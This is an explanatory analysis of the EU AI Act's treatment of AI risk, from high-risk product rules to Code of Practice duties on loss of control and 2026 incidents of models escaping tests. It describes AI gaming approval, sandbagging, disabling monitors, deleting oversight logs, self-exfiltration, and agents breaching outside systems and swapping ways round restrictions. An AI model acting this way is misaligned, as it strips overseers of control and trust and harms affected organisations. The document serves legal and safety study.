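# How the EU AI Act frames AI risk as product safety and reliability failure

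## What does the AI Act take from product-safety law, and what does it count as a risk?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member governments, followed on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its rules apply later, in stages. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly written ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU wrote binding law, and the drafters borrowed its core method from existing rules for products such as toys, lifts and radio equipment.

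### The product-safety method

Lawyers call the method the New Legislative Framework, after a package of EU laws from 2008. Legislators write only "essential requirements" into the law, in general terms. For example, a toy must not endanger the child who plays with it. European standards bodies then turn those requirements into harmonised standards, which are technical documents with measurements and test methods. If a manufacturer follows the standard, the product is presumed to meet the law. Manufacturers may use another technical solution, but they must then show that it satisfies the requirements.

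Before a product is sold, the manufacturer checks it against the requirements in a conformity assessment. For some riskier products, an independent "notified body" does this instead. If the product passes, the manufacturer attaches the CE marking, the two letters seen on most electrical goods in Europe, and can sell it in every member state. National market surveillance authorities then monitor products on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

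The AI Act repeats this sequence for what it calls high-risk AI systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on standards for robustness, lists the essential requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 as risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Standards bodies are still working on the technical detail. Their work includes EN 18228, which turns the Act's article on risk management into a process that a company can build into its quality management, according to VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026). Among the sensitive uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, so a company that sells hiring software, for example, assesses its own product.

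Several of the Act's definitions, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, apply the logic of product law to AI. The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means "the first making available" of the system or model on the Union market, including free supply in the course of a commercial activity. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that intended purpose.

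Software changes after sale far more than a toy does, so the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change counts. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new way of explaining results. Accuracy holds steady and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the clinicians think it is a different one and want a full re-assessment.

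### Probability, severity and the tiers

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, trace this definition to an engineering approach to risk and point to a similar one in the New Legislative Framework. The Act does not specify how to combine the two. If they are multiplied, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm graded 100 for severity equals a one-in-ten chance of a harm graded 1. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would rank the more severe harm higher. They also found no official method of calculation, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines, and warn of "risk hacking" if companies can choose their own.

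For the most part the legislature did the weighing in advance, by sorting uses of AI into tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts four:

- Unacceptable risk: nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.
- High risk: permitted, subject to the product requirements.
- Limited risk: duties of transparency, as Teichmann summarises the tier in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*.
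- Minimal risk: few duties or none. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, gives spam filters as an example.

Gasiola and colleagues count three, because legal scholars have argued that "limited risk" is not a separate level.

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex I, a list of existing product-safety laws. According to the European Commission, the system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require a third party to assess the product. Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property.

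In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this definition. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that serves solely for convenience, user assistance or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger someone. The regulation also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation.

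The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. Under Article 6(3), a provider can avoid the high-risk label if it judges that its system poses no significant risk. Classification under both routes starts from the intended purpose as the provider specifies it. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* puts intended purpose ahead of everything except whether the product is an AI system. The same model can therefore be minimal-risk in one product and high-risk in another, regardless of how capable it is.

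### What a provider of a high-risk system must do

Article 9 obliges the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. In the European Commission's *Article 9* text, the provider first identifies the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used for its intended purpose. It then estimates the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, evaluates other risks revealed by data from the market, and adopts measures against the risks it has identified. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". Before the system goes on the market, it must be tested against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

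The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires systems to be designed so that the people in charge can monitor them while they run and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". These people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Awareness may be a weak remedy, because *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

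Article 15 contains the requirements closest to ordinary engineering. Providers must design for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, keep performance consistent over the system's life, and declare its accuracy in the instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". These may arise within the system or in its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. The article suggests backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. It also covers attacks by outsiders, such as poisoned training data or inputs crafted to make the model err.

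Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both "demand resilience against performance disruptions". The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so on this reading a robust system keeps serving the purpose its provider intended, despite disruptions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly reads the article as saying that a system should continue to operate as intended while users or outsiders try to subvert its safeguards.

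The Act does not make clear how much resilience is enough. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that both the definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists the numerical threshold for an appropriate level of robustness as an item in its compliance checklist for developers of hiring tools, but Article 15 does not give one.

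### Where fundamental rights come in

Classic product law protects bodies and property. The AI Act has broader aims, set out in its first article (reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws): to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". This is why Annex III lists exam-scoring systems, which injure nobody physically but can shut someone out of an education through an unfair score. Rights are difficult to fit into the risk formula because it is hard to say how severe a loss of dignity or of a fair trial is, and scholars dispute whether the product model suits rights at all.

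Article 27 is the only requirement here that does not come from product law. It obliges certain deployers (organisations that use a system) to assess its impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that score credit or price life and health insurance. Other private employers are not covered. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that member states may demand stricter scrutiny than Article 27 does. The duties on providers, by contrast, are uniform across the EU, and the article describes them as built mainly around the free circulation of AI products.

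### A hiring system that fails in two ways

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software wrongly marks down good candidates whose CVs show a two-year gap for childcare. Once the high-risk rules apply, several of them cover this failure. Under Article 9, the provider should have identified discrimination as a foreseeable risk to a fundamental right and tested for it before sale. Article 10, on data quality, requires the provider to look for and correct such biases. Article 15 applies because the rankings are inaccurate, and its provision on feedback loops also applies if the software keeps learning from hiring decisions that its rankings have shaped. Under Article 14, the recruiter should be able to notice the pattern and override the ranking. Article 27 also requires an impact assessment if the employer is a city council, but not if it is a supermarket chain.

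Now suppose the company replaces the software with an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. It searches for candidates, writes to them, books interviews and hands the recruiter a shortlist. Its rankings are accurate, and they stay accurate when the data is messy or applicants try to trick it. But in training it earned rewards for shortlists that recruiters approved, and it has come to pursue approval for its own sake, a goal nobody gave it. It pursues that goal competently, holding back finished shortlists until just before the deadline because recruiters approve more readily when they are in a hurry.

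Article 15 does little to address an unwanted goal that leaves measured performance intact, as this agent's does. The agent's declared accuracy is true, no outsider has attacked it, and on Nolte and colleagues' reading there is no disruption for it to withstand. A lawyer could argue that the goal is itself a "fault", or cite the words "model flaws", though these appear in Article 15's paragraph on cybersecurity. If the goal started to reduce accuracy, the article would apply in the ordinary way.

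Article 9 covers more. The employer is using the agent for its intended purpose, so the provider's duty includes risks that stem from the agent's own goal, provided they are reasonably foreseeable, threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and could be reduced by better design. A late shortlist alone probably would not threaten fundamental rights, but hurried hiring decisions might. The provision on misuse does not apply, because the recruiter is not misusing the agent. If the provider failed to foresee the behaviour, data gathered while the agent is on the market might reveal it later, but only if somebody records when shortlists arrive.

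Article 14 comes closest. "Unexpected performance" is broad enough to describe the delays, and the recruiter can switch the agent off. But both safeguards depend on a person noticing the delays, and good shortlists give a recruiter little reason to look. The article also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A demanding regulator could read that word as a duty to test whether an agent works around its overseers, though the text does not spell out any such test.

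Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that works "for explicit or implicit objectives", so the legislature knew that a system can have aims that nobody wrote down. Yet Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not expressly require anyone to find out what those objectives are. The best support for a wider reading of these articles is recital 37 of the 2026 amendments, which includes "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Recitals guide courts but do not bind on their own. If the company sold a similar agent for booking business travel, Articles 9, 14 and 15 would not apply, because that use is outside both annexes. The relevant rules would be the separate ones for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the model's use.

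### What applies in December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 9, 14, 15 and 27 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain all four articles. The legislature said it postponed them because standards and national authorities were running late. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that the prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models continue to apply.

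| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The first eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, with a short grace period for some existing systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
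| High-risk requirements for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Section 5 of the same chapter, which covers conformity assessment and the CE marking, keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But Section 1, which contains the rules that make a system high-risk, is postponed, so for now providers have nothing to assess.

Systems that reach the market before the new dates may stay outside the requirements for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was on the market in time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company that starts selling hiring software in 2026 and leaves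 its design unchanged could therefore keep selling it to private employers after December 2027 without meeting Articles 9, 14 or 15. If a provider retrains an agent every few weeks, the dispute will be over which update counts as a significant change.

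## How do the rules for general-purpose models deal with loss of control?

The travel-booking agent falls outside the high-risk rules because of the purpose its provider sells it for. The Commission's 2021 draft judged all AI by its intended purpose. That works for a CV sorter, but a large language model may be used both to summarise a patient's file and to debug a bank's software. The company that trained it cannot name one purpose against which to measure accuracy or foresee misuse. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council therefore added Chapter V, a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief from the European Policy Centre, place these models outside the Act's four risk levels.

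### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The Act doesn't define "significant generality", as Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

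Providers of most general-purpose models have duties only on documentation and copyright. Stricter duties apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65), which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reprints, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Under Article 3(64), capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

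Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but only if the model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, falls outside these rules. Its smallest version took about 10^24 operations to train, but the guidelines require a general-purpose model to work in language, and ESM3 works in protein sequences.

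Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, doubts that this duty will cover every future case.
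- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

None of these duties depends on an intended purpose. Article 15 requires the provider of a hiring tool to show that it ranks applicants accurately, while Article 55 requires the provider of a frontier model to work out what the model's abilities could lead to, including when nobody is misusing them.

The words "control" and "alignment" come from recital 110, and Article 55 does not mention them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, international approaches have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as well as for models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital also lists model reliability among the factors that influence systemic risks in general, along with misuse, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools. On this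 wording, an unreliable model could create a systemic risk, and so could a highly reliable one that pursues something nobody wanted. "Unintended" contrasts with intentional misuse, so it refers to what people intended and leaves open whether the model has aims of its own.

### The Code of Practice

Article 56 provides for codes of practice to set out the rules in more detail, and the Commission published the Code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) credits it to 13 independent experts, and Torchio and Goodger count nearly 1,000 participants in the wider process. Nine of the experts are named on the Safety and Security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* lists three chairs: Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,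 and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit to signatories as a "presumption of conformity", the term that product law uses for harmonised standards. The Code's drafters, Samwald and colleagues, use weaker wording and write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". In practice, the Code serves in place of a harmonised standard until the standards bodies produce one.

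A provider that opts out of the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Code still informs how the Commission assesses those other means, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the Code. Meta refused, complaining that it would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach". It also reported that no Chinese company was on the list. By September 2026 the Commission listed xAI for that one chapter and 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

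The safety chapter applies to few of these companies. Its chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. In a statement included with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find criteria other than computing power.

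### Loss of control as one of four fixed risks

The chapter requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess four "specified" risks. Three of them are harms that a model might enable, typically by helping someone with bad intentions: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

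Loss of control does not require such a person. The chapter defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, the risk may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values, from deception, power-seeking or resistance to having goals changed, or from a model's capacity to reason about, copy or improve itself or to build other AI.

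The wording of the code of practice changed a good deal between drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, listed loss of control over "powerful autonomous" models, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code* shows automated use of models as a separate entry. The second draft put "loss of oversight" in the upper of two tiers, above "additional risks for consideration", according to Torchio and Goodger. Critics objected that the lower tier made serious concerns such as large-scale discrimination optional.

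By the third draft, in March 2025, "loss of control" was again one of the four risks that every provider had to assess. In its *EU AI Act* comments on that draft, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, opposed the selection. It considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four and wanted developers to focus on more immediate concerns than the state of the technology years ahead.

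The final text kept the four risks but dropped the condition that loss of control involve a powerful, autonomous model. The test is now whether people can still direct, change or stop the model. A chatbot that persuaded its operators never to switch it off would arguably qualify, even if it never acted on its own. The text now lists the autonomous creation of AI as one source of loss of control.

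The final version still seems to distinguish between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it because they read it as no longer doing so. A provider must always assess the four specified risks, but it assesses others, such as risks to privacy or mental health, only if its own analysis identifies them as systemic.

### Misalignment and unreliability on one list

The chapter groups the sources of systemic risk into a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its "affordances" and surroundings, such as access to tools or weak human oversight. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, Appendix 1.3.2 contains ten propensities, shortened here:

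1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. using capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. "hallucinating", spreading misinformation or obscuring sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. "lack of performance reliability"
7. lawlessness, meaning action without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's protected interests
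8. "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes of goal, or "power-seeking"
9. "colluding" with other AI
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI

Article 15 is almost entirely about the sixth entry. The appendix lists it alongside nine others and does not rank them. A provider therefore cannot clear a model just by showing that it performs reliably, or just by showing that it has no unwanted goals. The recruiting agent that holds back shortlists to win approval would easily fit the first entry, and perhaps the eighth, but the provider of the underlying model would have to act only if the tendency could cause harm on a systemic scale.

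Leaving both explanations open creates a practical problem because they call for different tests. Suppose an agent deletes the log that supervisors use to check its work. If it misread a command, engineers can run the task ten thousand times, count the deletions and expect a similar rate in similar use. If it deleted the log because entries lead to corrections, the count may not predict what it will do in use, since the agent may behave well whenever it can tell that it is being tested.

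The definition of loss of control fits the second explanation better. It names misalignment, deception and power-seeking as possible origins, but not unreliability. However, the list is open-ended and the risk is defined by its outcome, so the definition would also cover an ordinary software fault that stopped people from shutting a model down.

The chapter's glossary similarly defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, so nobody has to prove that the model meant to mislead. Its example is a model that detects a test and underperforms.

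### A frontier model goes through the process

A provider might want to sell a new model that writes and tests software for days at a time, and also let it help train its successor. The provider would first need a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, offers a template for a hypothetical developer in this position in its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). The provider's Framework must include an estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has so far. It must also assign responsibility for each part of the work, and the executive who monitors risk management may not also run research or product development. Providers that find this hard to arrange can consult a checklist in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

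The provider then writes scenarios for loss of control. In one, the model is told to speed up a training run and switches off a monitor that is slowing it down. In another, the model alters its successor's training data to pass on its own preferences. The provider can draw on Appendix 1.3, which lists relevant capabilities such as evading human oversight, recognising an evaluation and automating AI research.

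Providers must then run tests that are at least state of the art and include open-ended probing for behaviour that nobody predicted. For the monitor scenario, testers could give the model a slow task, leave the off switch within reach and record how often the model uses it. The chapter's example methods include "model organisms". Researchers train these models to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so they can study the flaw and check whether their tests find it.

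A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Appendix 3 requires techniques that minimise this risk, such as fine-tuning (a round of further training), better prompts, more computing time and better tools. If a little fine-tuning raises a score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. The test team should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for testing most risks.

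Appendix 3 also sets two minimum levels of effort for testing. Testers must draw as much capability out of the model as the relevant misusers could, and they must reproduce the tools and setup of the model's expected use. The first minimum adds little in the monitor scenario, which has no misuser. The second matters more because this model will help train its successor, so a test in an ordinary chat window would not be enough.

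Outside evaluators with no financial or operational dependence on the provider must also test the model. The provider can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, which would be hard to show for a more capable frontier model. It can also skip this if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty. After release, the provider must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

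The provider uses all this to estimate the probability and severity of harm, the two quantities in the Act's general definition of risk. Because there are so few past cases, a precise probability of losing control would be hard to defend, and the chapter allows a verbal score such as "moderate".

The provider also decides what level of risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. This provider might set its limit at a model that can disable a monitor unnoticed in half of all test runs, and act once the rate reaches 30 per cent to leave the required safety margin. CSET points out that companies must fix their chosen tolerance in advance, so they cannot quietly raise it when a launch is near.

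The chapter requires providers to base tiers on capabilities and makes propensities optional. This is a cautious choice for loss of control, and it makes the dispute about goals less pressing, because a model that can evade its overseers reaches the relevant tier even if no one can show that it is inclined to. The weakness is that a provider could also ignore propensities entirely and put an obedient model in the same tier as a scheming one of equal skill.

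If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. The ban on using the model would also cover using it to work on its successor. To reduce the risk, the provider could filter out training data that encourages misleading written reasoning, monitor outputs, or release the model to a few vetted customers first. The chapter's examples also include "defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations". The glossary lists AI models as possible insider threats, in the same entry as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Appendix 4.4 accordingly requires providers to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, and gives sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as the means.

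The provider must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the provider explains why the risk is acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also explains how it intends the model to behave, describes any use of the model in building or overseeing other models, and attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If training on examples of bad behaviour has made future bad behaviour harder to spot, the provider must report that too. The provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. For its most capable models, the provider generally has to update the report at least every six months.

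The provider does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. As with most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment and the authority checks afterwards. Torchio and Goodger worry that regulators may therefore discover a dangerous capability too late. Models released before the duties took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's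 first requests for information*.

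## Do the rules apply when a model escapes during a company's own tests?

The Code's process leads up to a model's release. But in 2026, models from three companies got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and at least one of the models was a prototype its developer never meant to sell.

### The incidents

In the best-known case, from July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype for internal research. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had left off the safeguards it uses for released models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

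OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It concluded that it needed to strengthen the models' alignment, its protections during tests, and its internal monitoring.

Two earlier OpenAI cases became public only in September, after outside researchers found them. One was in May on RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry suspended new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. Kovacs's *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (2026) explains that the researchers attributed the activity to OpenAI agents. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry, but said they had done so only for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' more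 serious allegation, that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

The other case involved DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI agents left about 18,000 messages there in the spring, swapping answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI called this a case of misalignment.

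Anthropic and Google had similar incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Anthropic later published a report on its incidents. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Google explained that the model believed the access was within the scope of the evaluation, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Google therefore described a mistake about the limits of the test, whereas OpenAI spoke of misalignment.

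The companies were often slow to tell anyone. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that Google waited nearly two months to inform the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. They also report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox.

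### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. It did not formally report the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September), but the AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German website incident to the EU. On 7 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier, speaking about that case, told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report." In *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, Reuters took this to mean a report on the website. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier does not identify the incident in the remarks quoted by The Star, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report.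 That report would not have covered the website, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two cases were unrelated. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived.

### Where the Act begins

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", which depends on concepts such as placing on the market. He thinks experts have not agreed on whether or how the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

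The question is difficult mainly because of two exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so a company that builds models to sell would struggle to rely on it. Article 2(8) is more useful to such a company because it excludes any research, testing or development activity before a model goes on the market or into service. It does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an unplanned escape does not fit that definition well.

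Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the affected model was unreleased and the test was internal. He considers the gap structural, since companies run their most demanding capability tests before release. He thinks aviation handles this better because its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

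Lawyers interviewed for Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also disputed how far the Commission's powers extend. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry: "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's definition supports him on this point, because putting a system into service means supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

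The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also begin a model's lifecycle at that run, and they include the provider's later work on the model, before or after release. Recital 114 of the Act refers to measures along the "entire model's lifecycle". Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold, which may well be before training ends.

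Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that the rules do not apply during such tests. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97 repeats this exclusion but adds that systemic-risk models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". That sentence comes straight after an exemption for models that a company uses purely internally, so it may mean only that systemic-risk models cannot use that exemption.

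These provisions are consistent if a company that sells a model must then show that it managed the risks from pre-training onwards, including during its own tests. This reading is harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale, such as OpenAI's prototype. The guidelines explain which stages of a model's life the duties cover, but they cannot remove an exclusion from the Act, and only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation.

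An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, according to Bot Mutiny, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the breach affected customers in the EU and that the Commission likens such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This argument would cover the prototype, but it is hard to find in Article 2(8), which ends the exemption when a model goes on the market or into service and does not mention effects on the market.

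The Commission has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that Sol is already available in Europe, so its provider has duties under the Act. If Sol was on the EU market when the test took place, Article 2(8) does not obviously apply to it. OpenAI could still argue that it was testing a different version, modified to refuse less often. The Commission could reply that, under the 2025 guidelines, a provider's later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle.

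### Which escapes count as serious incidents

Even where the Act applies, a provider must report only "serious incidents". Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
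- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition depends on what harm followed, so an escape alone does not qualify, and it doesn't matter whether the model pursued an unwanted goal or misunderstood its instructions. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face breach qualifies, since it caused none of the listed harms. A regulator could try to apply the third category if the agents had exposed personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose any.

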